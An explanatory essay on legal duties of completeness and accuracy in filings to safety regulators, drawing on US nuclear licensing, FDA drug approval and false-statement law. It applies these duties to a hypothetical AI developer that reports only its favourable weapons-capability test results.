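# Legal duties of completeness and accuracy in submissions to safety regulators

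## What it means for a submission to be complete and accurate

Legal duties of completeness and accuracy require a company to tell a safety regulator the truth about whatever it wants to build, sell or operate, and the stricter ones require it to disclose everything that matters. Nuclear licensing and drug approval have had such duties for decades, and legislators have recently written some for the largest AI models. The duties apply to submissions, which are any documents or statements a company gives a regulator, including applications, periodic reports, incident reports and answers to questions. Submissions consist mostly of risk evidence, meaning test results, incident records and analyses that bear on how dangerous a product or model is.

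Safety regulators produce little of the evidence they review. A utility surveys the ground under its planned reactor, a drug company runs its trials, and regulators read what these companies send in. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its general rule on completeness and accuracy in 1987, its secretary circulated a notice explaining that the rule was needed because the agency cannot carry out its legal responsibilities unless the companies it licenses send it complete, accurate and timely information (Chilk 1987, *Staff Requirements*).

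AI regulators depend on companies at least as heavily. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers first submit the results of their own safety tests and that independent bodies take on some of the testing only later, because outsiders would need special access to the model and perhaps to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Some risks also depend on how a company uses and guards its models internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) therefore recommends giving outside evaluators the same access as the developer's own risk staff, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would likewise verify safety claims through deep access to non-public information. Until such access becomes routine, regulators will know mostly what developers choose to report about their models.

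### Ten tests out of twelve

Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the AI models that require the most computation, runs twelve tests of whether its new model could help someone build a weapon. Ten give reassuring results and two give alarming ones. The developer reports only the ten, and everything in its submission is true. This is selective reporting, which means giving a regulator or the public the favourable part of the risk evidence and leaving out the rest.

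Invented but plausible numbers show how much a submission can mislead a regulator by omitting two alarming results out of twelve. Suppose a dangerous model gives an alarming result in one test out of five, a harmless model does so in one out of a hundred, the tests are independent, and the regulator initially considers either kind of model equally likely. Ten clean results multiply the odds of danger by (0.80/0.99)¹⁰, or about 0.12, leaving the regulator with roughly an 11% chance that the model is dangerous. The two alarming results multiply the odds by a further (0.20/0.01)², or 400, which raises the chance to about 98%. The percentages depend on the numbers chosen, but as long as alarming results are rare for harmless models, two of them outweigh many clean ones.

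### Lies, half-truths and pure omissions

US lawyers have settled terms for the ways a company can mislead. The clearest statement of them comes from an investor protection case, *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a company could be liable for saying nothing. Macquarie owned terminals that stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. An international rule adopted in 2016 capped the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. Its share price fell about 41% after it announced a drop in storage contracts, and an investor sued under a rule against misleading statements.

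A lie is an untrue statement. The developer in the example would be lying if it filed the ten results and added that it had run no other tests.

A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. The filing of ten results is a half-truth, at least if it reads as an account of the developer's weapons testing, because a regulator would then take the ten results for the whole set.

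A pure omission is silence that does not make any statement misleading. The developer would commit one by filing nothing at all about weapons. In the Court's example, a child who has eaten an entire cake commits a pure omission if he says nothing about it to his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert.

The investor, supported by the US government, argued that the distinction disappears when the law requires disclosure. A separate regulation obliged Macquarie to report known trends that were likely to affect its business. Because readers know this, the argument went, a report that leaves out a trend in effect tells them that there is none. By the same reasoning, if the law required an AI developer to report its findings on weapons, a filing that left out weapons altogether would amount to a statement that it had found nothing there. The justices unanimously rejected the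 argument. The rule refers to "statements made", and they held that a court must find a statement before it can ask what would have kept it from misleading. They did not decide when a statement counts as a half-truth, however. Someone who wanted to hold the developer to account under such a rule would still have to establish what the ten results implied about the others, and a title such as "selected results" would make that harder.

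Silence is usually punishable only where there is a duty to disclose, meaning a legal obligation to report a given fact. Macquarie may have breached such a duty, and the Court noted that the securities regulator could still enforce it directly. Investors can also sue if the omission turns something the company said into a half-truth.

### The five parts of a duty

Duties to regulators differ in what triggers them, how complete the filing must be, what counts as material, what state of mind the authorities must prove, and what sanction applies. A difference in any one of these can change the outcome for the developer that filed ten results.

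An application, a scheduled date, an official's question, an accident or a company's own discovery of something worrying may trigger its duties to a safety regulator. The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) has more than one trigger. Paragraph (a) applies to whatever a licensee or applicant gives the agency, and to records that the law requires it to keep. Paragraph (b) gives a company two working days to notify the agency once it has identified information as having a significant implication for public health and safety or for common defence and security.

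Whether the duty applies also depends on whom it binds. A 2019 NRC notice describes a petitioner's complaint that the completeness rule did not cover vendors and contractors who seek the agency's approval for their own work, and that they should meet the same standard. The agency ended the petition without extending the rule. It had found only one relevant case of bad information with safety significance, RadWaste Monitor reported. Under such a rule, an outside laboratory that ran the twelve tests and reported directly to the regulator could omit two without breaching the duty.

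The NRC requires information to be "complete and accurate in all material respects", which does not mean that a submission must include everything. In response to commenters' concerns, the notice that Chilk circulated explained that a reviewer's request for more information does not necessarily mean that the original filing was incomplete. By the same reasoning, a developer could report ten tests without their raw transcripts and wait for the regulator to ask for them, but it could hardly omit the existence of two other tests, because the regulator would not know to ask about them.

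The transcripts differ from the missing tests in their materiality. The Department of Justice's *Materiality*, a page in its manual for prosecutors, takes the usual test from the Supreme Court's *Kungys v. United States*, a 1988 citizenship case. A concealment or misrepresentation is material if it has a "natural tendency to influence" the decision or could have influenced it, whether or not it did. The developer therefore gains nothing by proving that the regulator would have let the model through anyway. But not every false statement is material. Kungys had misstated his date and place of birth, and the Court did not find this material because the government had not shown that either fact was relevant to his naturalisation petition, or that the truth would predictably have led officials to other facts that were.

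Not every law requires a falsehood to be material. In *United States v. Wells*, the Supreme Court (1997) held that knowingly making a false statement to a federally insured bank is a crime even if the falsehood is immaterial. For a duty of completeness, though, some materiality limit is hard to avoid. Commenters on the NRC's rule predicted that cautious companies would flood the agency with paper. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly recommends a narrow initial definition of reportable AI incidents because too many reports would hide the important ones.

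The test is awkward to apply to AI because it requires a decision that the evidence could influence. An agency that licenses reactors makes such a decision on every application, but an agency that only receives developers' reports may have no approval to withhold. The relevant decision would then have to be a smaller one, such as whether to ask questions or send inspectors. There is a precedent in the NRC's enforcement policy, which treats incomplete information as a significant violation if the full version would probably have led to an additional inspection or a formal request for information.

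State of mind is what the authorities must prove about the filer's knowledge or care. The requirement ranges from intent to deceive, through knowledge and negligence, to strict liability, where they need to prove nothing about the filer's state of mind. The two alarming results might be missing because a database dropped them, because a manager noticed that the count looked short and signed anyway, or because a manager deleted them to meet a launch date. The same ten results would mislead the regulator equally in each case, but the law would treat all three cases alike only under strict liability.

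In *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit accepted something close to strict liability for false statements in nuclear licensing. The utility had made seven material false statements about geological faulting at the site of a planned power station, though everyone involved agreed that it had believed they were true. The court still upheld a $32,500 penalty, agreeing with the agency that the utility did not have to know the statements were false to be liable.

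The False Claims Act, which covers fraudulent claims for government money, is further up the scale. It requires the claimant to have acted knowingly. The Supreme Court explained in *Universal Health Servs., Inc. v. U.S. & Mass. ex rel. Escobar* (2016) that this includes actual knowledge, reckless disregard of the truth and deliberate ignorance of it. The manager who signed the short list might well have acted with reckless disregard. In safety testing, deliberate ignorance can take the form of stopping after the tenth test to avoid having to report an eleventh.

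Sanctions range from a formal citation through fines and loss of a licence to criminal prosecution, and can vary for violations of the same rule. In its 1987 notice, the NRC sorted violations into severity levels by the filer's state of mind and the importance of what was missing, and indicated that it would normally take no action over an error that a company promptly corrected before the agency relied on it. The label for a violation may itself work as a sanction. Before 1987 the NRC could charge even an innocent mistake as a "material false statement", which to most people means a lie. It decided to keep the term for egregious cases, partly because companies might withhold information for fear of the label. A few commenters disagreed, arguing that the threat of the label for a wide range of errors would push companies to report fully and on time.

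### Four kinds of rule

Most laws in this field use one or more of four rules. The first bans false statements. The second bans misleading statements, including half-truths, and the securities rule in *Macquarie* is of this kind. The third requires a complete filing, so it also covers silence on a subject that the filing should have dealt with. In *Macquarie*, the Supreme Court contrasted the securities rule with a provision of this third kind, which makes companies liable if the document they file before selling securities leaves out a fact "required to be stated therein".

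A duty to update requires a company to correct or add to a submission when new information appears. Without one, a company could file ten clean results on Monday and withhold two alarming ones that arrived on Friday, because the filing was accurate and complete when it was made.

The table shows how each rule applies to variants of the example, assuming that the two results are material and that the developer knowingly withholds them.

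| What the developer does | Ban on false statements | Ban on misleading statements | Demand for a complete filing | Duty to update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files ten results and states that it ran no other tests | Breach | Breach | Breach | No breach if limited to new results |
| Files ten results as its weapons testing and does not mention the other two | No breach | Breach | Breach | No breach if limited to new results |
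| Files nothing about weapons | No breach | No breach | Breach, if the law requires a filing on weapons | No breach if limited to new results |
| Files all its results, then gets two alarming ones later and keeps quiet | No breach | No breach, unless it repeats the old claim | No breach | Breach |

The ban on misleading statements gives developers a reason to disclose less. A developer with two bad results is safest if it publishes nothing on the subject, and a developer that describes its testing at length takes on the most legal risk. A legislator who wants more disclosure therefore cannot rely on such a ban alone.

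A statute's wording does not always make clear which kind of rule it contains. The Atomic Energy Act allows the NRC to revoke a licence for a "material false statement". The agency read this apparent ban on lying as also covering silence on issues of major importance to a licensing decision, and the Fourth Circuit upheld that reading because of the agency's mandate to protect the public. A court that read the phrase as closely as the Supreme Court read "statements made" in 2024 might reject it. The question matters less to nuclear licensees now, because the 1987 rule explicitly requires completeness.

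Duties to update also have a weakness, because somebody must decide whether new information is important enough to report. The NRC left this decision to the company. A licensee breaches paragraph (b) only if it fails to report information that it has itself identified as significant. The agency argued that companies would find this clearer than guessing what officials would consider material, and that inspectors can tell from objective signs whether a company recognised the information's significance. The developer in the example would escape liability if nobody on its staff ever classed the two results as significant and it left no evidence of having considered them so.

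Several kinds of evidence bear on the factual question of whether penalties make companies file bad results. Economic theory can be used to predict what a self-interested company would do, but only given assumptions about how often regulators detect omissions. Experiments can isolate the effect of one change, but usually on people with far less at stake than a company facing a delayed launch. Compliance records from before and after a crackdown cover real filers but include only the omissions that somebody noticed. Case files have the same gap, though they can show in detail how a particular omission came about. What AI developers publish about their own testing may also leave out bad results. A drop in recorded violations after a large fine could mean that companies had become more honest, or that they had become more careful about what they wrote down.

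## The rules for nuclear licensees and drug sponsors

A nuclear company can lose its licence for a "material false statement", and US drug law has a similar provision. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act directs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to withdraw a drug's approval if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. Neither provision mentions omissions. The NRC interpreted its provision to cover them in a single enforcement case, and eleven years later it wrote a rule on them. Unlike the NRC, the FDA has staff who know which results to expect, because a company usually has to send the agency its plan for a human trial before the trial starts.

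### The fault at North Anna

Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) applied to build four reactors at North Anna, in rural Virginia, and made its false statements about the site between 1968 and 1973. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975), a local geology professor told the company's resident engineer in 1970 that serious faulting was evident in the rock. The engineer did not understand what this meant and did not tell his superiors. In April 1973, about a week after beginning its own study of the fault, the company filed a safety report stating that faulting at the site "is neither known nor is it suspected".

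A citizens' group, the North Anna Environmental Coalition, made the matter public that August by asking the government to reopen the licensing proceedings. Investigators then confirmed that a fault ran through the excavations for all four reactors. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, decided that the fault was inactive and let construction continue. It also opened a separate inquiry into the statements.

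In 1975 the licensing board found twelve material false statements. It treated VEPCO as knowing whatever its employees had been told, reasoning that a company could otherwise escape responsibility whenever an engineer or contractor failed to pass something on. It also ruled that an omission could be a false statement and that VEPCO's good faith was irrelevant. The board accepted that a penalty cannot deter an innocent act, but said it can deter ignorance by giving companies a reason to gather information more carefully.

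On appeal the NRC's commissioners kept these principles but cut the findings to seven. They considered three omissions, which were two failures to tell a licensing hearing about suspected faulting and one failure to hand over reports by the company's geological consultant. They judged materiality by whether a reasonable member of the agency's staff should consider the information in doing his job. The coalition had wanted the standard of an ordinary citizen, who might worry about a fault that a geologist would dismiss. The commissioners also cleared VEPCO of two charges over a consultant's opinion. The Fourth Circuit agreed that VEPCO had not made a false statement, even if the opinion was wrong, because the consultant had sincerely held it and had based it on adequate investigation.

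The board fined VEPCO $60,000, the maximum of $5,000 for each statement, and the commissioners later cut this almost by half. The company had already spent about $600 million at the site. The board declined to suspend the construction permits because the fault was inactive, the public would need the electricity, and nobody had set out to deceive. The Environmental Law Reporter objected that companies must report faults so that the agency can judge them early, and that withholding one defeats this purpose even if the fault later proves harmless. This seems right, because VEPCO did not know in 1970 that the fault was inactive, and a lighter sanction for a fault that turns out to be harmless rewards luck.

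The precedent did not lead to heavy fines for omissions. In December 1986 the NRC's chairman sent a congressman a list of all 25 of the agency's enforcement actions over material false statements (Zech, 1986). Two of the later cases involved only an omission or an incomplete answer. Pacific Gas & Electric had not told a licensing board about an audit of a contractor at its Diablo Canyon plant, and Cleveland Electric had answered questions about herbicides incompletely. Both companies received a notice of violation but no fine. In two cases at the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, the agency proposed fines for a mix of false statements and omissions. It withdrew one, for $125,000, and had not yet decided on the other, for $500,000.

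Affirmative false statements drew heavier penalties. Boston Edison paid $250,000 for a false written statement followed by a failure to report a violation. The agency revoked a licence in only one of the 25 cases, after the manager of a testing laboratory wilfully lied to an inspector.

### Section 50.9, clause by clause

The NRC replaced this case law with *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987). Paragraph (a) covers information that an applicant or licensee provides to the agency in any form, from a remark to an inspector to a sworn application. However, Chilk records that the agency normally takes no action over an incomplete unsworn remark unless the remark concerns something significant and comes from a supervisor or someone more senior. A company can still be liable for an innocent mistake if the agency sends it a transcript and it does not correct the mistake.

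The paragraph also covers records that the law requires a company to keep, even if no official asks for them. One commenter predicted a "compliance nightmare" if the standard applied to internal quality assurance files, which get far less scrutiny than a formal filing. The agency replied that an incomplete file was already a violation. Inspectors work from such files, so a false one can mislead the regulator even if it is never submitted. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-64* (1987) describes how supervisors at a security contractor had the training records of more than 40 armed guards falsified.

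The words "shall be complete and accurate" contain no reference to knowledge or care, so the rule keeps the strict liability of North Anna, softened only by the agency's choice of sanction. The phrase "in all material respects" also keeps the North Anna test of materiality. The agency maintained that paragraph (a) created no new obligation and only moved an existing one from a decision into a regulation.

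Paragraph (b) covers information that nobody has asked for. Its two-day deadline applies only once the company has identified the information as significant, which gives the company a reason not to find out what its evidence means. It is safer for the company to leave a worrying result half analysed, or with someone too junior to interpret it, than to ask a senior engineer for a written opinion.

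At North Anna, the resident engineer who heard about the fault in 1970 was such a junior recipient. The licensing board held VEPCO responsible for what he had heard, but under paragraph (b) the company's silence over the next few years would probably have been lawful, because nobody there had recognised the fault as significant. Paragraph (a) would still have applied to the 1973 report, which denied that anyone suspected a fault. A company in VEPCO's position today therefore risks more by describing its geology than by keeping quiet about an ambiguous finding, unless another rule requires it to report the finding.

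The agency wrote paragraph (b) to cover information that fell outside specific reporting duties, and several of those duties apply regardless of how serious the company thinks the matter is. Reactor operators must telephone the agency within hours of certain listed events and usually send a written report within 60 days. Part 21 of the agency's regulations, which deals with defective components, requires both licensees and suppliers to evaluate a deviation from the specification to see whether it could create a substantial safety hazard. A company can breach Part 21 by failing to investigate. The enforcement policy that accompanied the 1987 rule gave examples of significant violations, including an inadequate review that led a company to miss a Part 21 report.

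*§ 52.6 Completeness and accuracy of information*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, applies the general rule to reactor designs and combined licences in almost the same words. It also binds companies that want the NRC to approve a standard design, whether or not they will operate a reactor.

### Severity levels and deliberate misconduct

Level I is the worst of the NRC's severity levels. Under the 1987 policy, a licensee official who shows careless disregard for accuracy commits a Level II violation even if the missing fact would have changed little. An honest mistake is also Level II if the full information would probably have led the agency to take regulatory action, such as ordering the company to show why it should keep its licence. If the information would probably have led only to a further inspection or a formal question, the mistake is Level III.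 Level IV covers less serious errors that are still more than minor.

Careless disregard here means more than negligence. One commissioner described it as a reckless or callous indifference to one's responsibilities. By these standards, VEPCO's silence would have reached at least Level III, even though the company acted in good faith, because news of the fault led to a substantial further inquiry.

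Congress raised the ceiling on NRC fines to $100,000 per violation per day in 1980, and inflation adjustments have since taken it above $300,000. Penalties can therefore run to millions, as FirstEnergy's did after it gave incomplete answers about its Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. Under the current policy, the base fine depends on the severity of the violation, falling from the full amount at Level I to half at Level III. The agency also gives credit for finding the problem and for correcting it, and a company that earns both credits can avoid a fine for a Level III violation. This gives a company some reason to report an old omission it discovers, but much less reason to search for one, since an omission that nobody notices also brings no fine.

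The agency generally ranks violations at operating reactors by how much they raise the risk of an accident. Most paperwork failures would look trivial by that measure, so the agency still uses severity levels for violations that interfere with its ability to regulate, such as providing incomplete information.

A separate rule, adopted in 1991, covers deliberate misconduct by individuals. The completeness rule binds only companies that hold or want NRC approval, so the agency previously had little power over a contractor's employee who falsified a record. NRC (1992) explained to licensees that it could now act directly against anyone who deliberately causes a violation, with or without a licence. The rule also forbids giving the agency or a licensee information known to be incomplete in some material respect. The agency can therefore act against a consultant who deletes two bad results from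 a report to his client, even if the client passes the report on in good faith.

The rule covers only deliberate acts, so it does not cover careless consultants. The petition the agency dropped in 2019 would have closed this gap. The agency's staff were not much concerned, and RadWaste Monitor reported that they pointed to the existing power to revoke the licences of those who make material false statements. That power is of little use against a contractor without a licence.

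### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

An executive order in May 2025 required the NRC to rewrite its regulations. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists more than two dozen separate rules and gives a deadline of 18 months after the order for the final versions. The duty of completeness remains in place so far. Both paragraphs of the Part 52 version were still in force in August 2026. In *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, gHale (2026) lists ten main changes in the broad reactor proposal that the agency released in September, and none concerns the completeness rule.

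Several of the proposed changes, though, concern the specific reporting duties around the completeness rule. The September proposal would update the requirements for reporting defects and nonemergency events and would reduce routine reports and recordkeeping. A separate proposal on nuclear materials facilities would drop some reports and extend the deadlines for others, as Power Magazine (2026) reported. Paragraph (b) of the completeness rule covers whatever the specific duties leave out, so if one of them is removed, the law would still cover the information, but reporting it would depend on the company recognising its significance rather than on a fixed trigger. If the final rules delete many fixed triggers, more reporting will depend on paragraph (b), the weakest part of the completeness rule.

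A final rule on contested licensing hearings also affects what outsiders can learn. In proceedings announced from 3 December 2026, parties need not disclose nonpublic drafts or certain internal communications to one another. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes this as writing down a common practice, so the effect may be modest. But drafts have mattered before. In 1982 the NRC cited Pacific Gas & Electric because its representatives had denied receiving drafts of a contractor's report that company officials already had. At North Anna, an opponent of the plant raised the alarm, rather than the agency's staff.

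Another new rule allows applicants for commercial reactor licences to reuse test data from demonstration reactors that the Department of Energy or the military authorised. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported that, according to the NRC, the rule does not alter any underlying requirement. Paragraph (a) would apply to the data once an applicant submits it. However, another department will have supervised the tests, and some of the results may be classified. The NRC will need to find out whether the applicant has included unfavourable results.

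### What a drug application must contain

Drug law relies less on a general standard of completeness than on a list of what must be submitted. The statute requires "full reports of investigations" made to show whether a drug is safe and effective, and the FDA's regulation on the content of applications explains what that means. A sponsor, the company that runs the trials and seeks approval, must report every investigation of the drug that it has sponsored. It must also submit any other pertinent information it has obtained from any source, at home or abroad, including unpublished papers and studies of uses for which it is not seeking approval.

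The regulation requires a sponsor to include discontinued and incomplete controlled trials, even if it stopped a trial early and never analysed the data. For each of these trials, it must provide the protocol (the written plan of the trial) and a brief description of the results. The sponsor must also send the individual record of every patient who died during a trial or dropped out because of an adverse event, even if the patient was taking a placebo or the sponsor says the death had nothing to do with the drug. It must also submit tabulated patient data from its main trials, which FDA statisticians can use to repeat the analysis.

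A nuclear applicant has to judge whether an omitted fact would matter to a reviewer. A drug sponsor makes fewer such judgements because the regulation lists specific items that the file must include, such as the death of a patient on placebo. Under this approach, sponsors must send a great deal of irrelevant information, and the list can still omit something important. The clause on pertinent information from any source is meant to cover those omissions, but it requires the sponsor to judge what is pertinent.

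The duty continues while the FDA reviews the application. The sponsor must update the file four months after filing, and again if it resubmits after a rejection, with new safety information that could affect the warnings on the drug's label.

### Reports during trials and after approval

Sponsors also report at other times, on several different clocks.

| What happens | Deadline | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|
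| Unexpected fatal or life-threatening suspected reaction in a trial | 7 calendar days | When the sponsor first receives the information |
| Other serious and unexpected suspected reaction in a trial | 15 calendar days | When the sponsor determines that it qualifies |
| Serious and unexpected adverse event with an approved drug | 15 calendar days | When the company first receives the information |
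| Contamination or certain other defects in a distributed batch | 3 working days | When the company receives the information |
| Other adverse events with an approved drug | Quarterly for three years, then yearly | On fixed dates |

The 15-day clock for trials, like the duty in the NRC's paragraph (b), starts only when the company reaches a conclusion. But the FDA also requires sponsors to promptly review all safety information they receive from any source. A sponsor that leaves reports of liver damage unread to keep the clock from starting breaches this duty. Paragraph (b) is not paired with a duty to review, although Part 21 serves a similar purpose for defective components.

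The sponsor must still decide whether an event in a trial counts as a suspected reaction, which requires some evidence that the drug caused it. The FDA tightened this definition in 2010 because sponsors were sending it many individual cases that nobody could interpret. Sponsors seem to have kept sending such cases. *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), by Jarow, Casak and colleagues, most of them FDA staff, examined 160 randomly chosen urgent reports from cancer drug trials and found that only 22 were informative. This supports the commenters who warned the NRC in 1987 about excessive paperwork, at least where companies can avoid risk by reporting everything. A bad result is also easier to hide among many reports, though the study did not test whether any sponsor had hidden one.

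While trials continue, the sponsor must state in an annual report how many patients it planned to enrol in each trial, how many entered and how many dropped out, and must list the patients who died. After approval, the company must report each year on significant new information about the drug and summarise its completed but unpublished trials. The regulation treats a trial as complete one year after it ends, so that a company cannot postpone the summary indefinitely by leaving the analysis unfinished.

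### Sanctions for drug sponsors

The FDA can refuse or withdraw approval if an application contains an untrue statement of a material fact, without having to prove that the sponsor knew it was untrue. The statute does not settle whether this covers a missing trial, though the FDA could argue, much as the NRC did about North Anna, that a file presented as a full report is untrue if it leaves something out. The rules for trials are clearer, allowing the FDA to stop a sponsor's research if a filing contains an untrue statement or "omits material information" that the regulations require. The FDA may also withdraw an approval if a company repeatedly or deliberately fails to make required reports.

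Failing to make a required report is also a crime. It is a misdemeanour even if prosecutors cannot prove intent, and a felony if the company intended to defraud or mislead. In *United States v. Park* (1975) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the violation, and the same part of the statute applies to drug reports. GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 2012 over safety data missing from its reports on the diabetes drug Avandia.

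The FDA's 1991 data-integrity policy may be the greater threat to a large company. The agency adopted it after a scandal in which generic drug makers had bribed FDA reviewers and some had passed off the brand-name product as their own in tests. If the agency finds that a company has committed fraud, made untrue statements of material fact, or paid bribes, and that this raises significant questions about the reliability of its data, it can stop the scientific review of the company's pending applications until somebody has checked the data. To have the review resumed, the company must cooperate with the investigation, identify those responsible and remove them from positions of authority over data, and audit its own applications, preferably with an outside consultant.

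FDA reviewers normally assume that a sponsor's data are genuine. Under the agency's Application Integrity Policy, the company has to show that they are, and one bad file can delay others that contain no false data. A generic drug maker earns most when it reaches the market early, so the delay may cost it more than any fine. The FDA applied the policy in 2009 to an Indian plant belonging to Ranbaxy, a large generic manufacturer.

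Congress reinforced the policy in 1992. It required the FDA to bar people convicted of felonies connected with drug approval from working for the industry, and it created civil penalties of up to $1 million for companies. One of these penalties applies to anyone who knowingly fails to disclose a material fact that they were obliged to disclose. It covers only generic drugs, so it does not apply to the sponsors of new drugs, whose trials produce most of the evidence about risk.

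### The list of trials already begun

These sanctions all depend on somebody noticing the omission, and the FDA is far better placed to do so than the NRC. A sponsor that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first submit an investigational new drug application and wait 30 days, during which the FDA can block the trial. The sponsor must then submit the protocol for each later study before enrolling anyone, and report annually on how each trial is going. By the time it applies for approval, the FDA has years of records to check the application against.

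The developer in the earlier example ran twelve weapons tests and reported the ten clean ones. If it had been required to file a plan for each test in advance, an official could have compared the plans with the reported results and asked for the missing two, without knowing anything about weapons or suspecting the developer of anything. The developer could not have hoped to present ten results as the whole set, and if it had refused to explain the gap, the official would have drawn his own conclusions.

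*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008) shows why this access matters. Turner, Matthews and colleagues compared 74 trials registered with the FDA with the versions published in medical journals. The FDA's reviewers had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published all but one of these. Of the other 36, which the reviewers judged negative or questionable, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published in a form that made the result look favourable. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, although the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

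The companies had filed the trials with the FDA, but they could be selective in the journals, where editors had no list of trials to check against. The FDA's list may have kept the companies honest, but so may its power to refuse approval or prosecute. Because the agency knew about all 74 trials, it could tell which were missing from the literature. Public trial registries were later meant to give outsiders similar knowledge.

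The FDA's list of trials is incomplete. A sponsor may run a trial abroad without notifying the FDA first if it later reports the results. It may also be able to study an approved drug without filing a new protocol if the study does not support a new use or raise the risk to patients. Companies usually run animal tests before they contact the agency at all. In each case a company must still report what it finds, but FDA staff have no list to check its report against. A list of trials also doesn't show every new analysis of old data. For example, a company could pool its finished trials and find important evidence of risk, such as an excess of heart attacks, without starting anything it had to register.

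Under European Union food law, companies that want approval for products such as pesticides and food additives have had to notify the European Food Safety Authority since March 2021 of the studies they commission for their applications. The laboratories must also notify the authority, which makes it harder for a company to leave a study off the list. If a notified study is missing from the application without a valid reason, the authority treats the application as invalid and starts assessing it only six months after the company supplies the study. This sanction requires no proof that the company meant to mislead, and the delay immediately affects a company waiting to sell a product.

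NRC applicants do not file an equivalent list. VEPCO did not have to tell the government that it had commissioned a geological report, so the staff had no reason to ask for it.

### The two regimes compared

| Part of the duty | Nuclear licensees | Drug sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any submission or legally required record. Unrequested information within two working days, once the company has identified it as significant. Separate rules for listed events and defects. | The plan for a new trial, an application, a serious unexpected reaction, and fixed dates each year. |
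| Completeness | A general standard: "complete and accurate in all material respects". | A detailed list, including abandoned trials and every patient death, plus any other pertinent information. |
| Materiality | Whether the information could influence the agency or a reasonable reviewer should consider it. | Mostly settled in advance by the list. An untrue statement must concern a material fact to cost a company its approval. |
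| State of mind | None for an incomplete submission. Recognition of significance for unrequested information. Deliberate conduct for individuals under the 1991 rule. | None for withdrawal over an untrue statement or for the misdemeanour of failing to report. Intent to defraud or mislead for a felony. |
| Sanction | Citations graded by severity, fines, and loss of the licence. | Refusal or withdrawal of approval, suspended review of other applications, prosecution, and exclusion from the industry. |

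## US false-statement law and silence

The duties in nuclear and drug law mostly bind companies that hold or want an approval, but US criminal law also forbids anyone to lie to the federal government. The main provision, section 1001 (*Statements or entries generally* in the U.S. Code), covers contractors, outside laboratories and the employees who fill in the forms. Prosecutors can readily use it against a lie, but they can use it against silence only if another law already required the person to speak.

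### The three branches of section 1001

The section applies to "any matter within the jurisdiction" of the executive, legislative or judicial branch of the federal government. It creates three offences, and for each the defendant must have acted "knowingly and willfully":

- concealing, covering up or falsifying a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device";
- making a materially false, fictitious or fraudulent statement;
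- making or using a document that the defendant knows to contain a materially false statement or entry.

The maximum prison term is five years, or eight if the matter involves terrorism or certain sexual offences. A court can fine a company up to $500,000 for each offence, or twice the gain or loss if that is more.

A false statement can be a crime even if it is not made under oath or in writing. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a union official who answered "no" when federal agents asked whether he had taken money from an employer. Declining to answer would not have been a crime. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the result but worried that the law gave prosecutors the power "to manufacture crimes". SC Lawyer's *1001 is the Loneliest Number* (2020) presents her warning alongside similar complaints from scholars and other judges.

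A person can also be liable for a false statement without dealing directly with the government. In *United States v. Yermian* (1984), an employee of a defence contractor had given false answers on a security questionnaire, which his employer passed on to the Department of Defense. He said he had no idea it would go there, but the Supreme Court held that prosecutors did not have to prove he knew. A laboratory that falsified two of a developer's twelve weapons tests could therefore be liable even if only the developer wrote to the regulator. The NRC's completeness rule does not bind contractors, and the false-statement law fills part of this gap by covering those who lie on purpose.

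Since 2014 the Department of Justice has accepted that "willfully" in the federal false-statement statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, means the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful. VEPCO paid a civil penalty under nuclear law for what it filed about North Anna, but it could not have committed this crime because it sincerely believed its filings.

In *Kungys*, the citizenship case, the Supreme Court took its "natural tendency to influence" test of materiality from lower courts that had been applying section 1001 and similar laws. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), it applied the test to section 1001 and held that the jury must decide whether a falsehood was material. Gaudin had made false statements on forms for federally insured mortgages, and the trial judge had told the jurors that the statements were material as a matter of law. The Court divided materiality into three questions: what the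 defendant said, what decision the agency was trying to make, and whether the statement could have influenced that decision.

A prosecutor therefore has to identify a specific decision and explain it to laypeople. The NRC's commissioners could rely on their own sense of what a staff geologist would want to know, but jurors need witnesses from the agency to explain this. The defence can call former officials to testify that the information would not have mattered to anyone there.

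### The duty behind concealment

Only the concealment branch can apply to someone who has made no statement. The leading case on its limits is that of David Safavian, who was chief of staff of the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property. In 2002 the lobbyist Jack Abramoff invited him on a golfing trip to Scotland, and Safavian asked the agency's ethics office whether he could accept the flight. He described Abramoff as a lobbyist with "no business before GSA". He did not tell the ethics office, or the agent who later investigated the trip, that he had been helping Abramoff with information about two government properties. A jury convicted him of concealing this help.

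In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), the D.C. Circuit reversed the defendant's convictions for concealment. Both sides agreed that concealment requires a legal duty to disclose, but the government relied only on general principles of conduct for federal employees, such as a duty to "put forth honest effort". The court held that the duty must come from "specific requirements for disclosure of specific information", because a criminal defendant is entitled to fair warning of what the law forbids.

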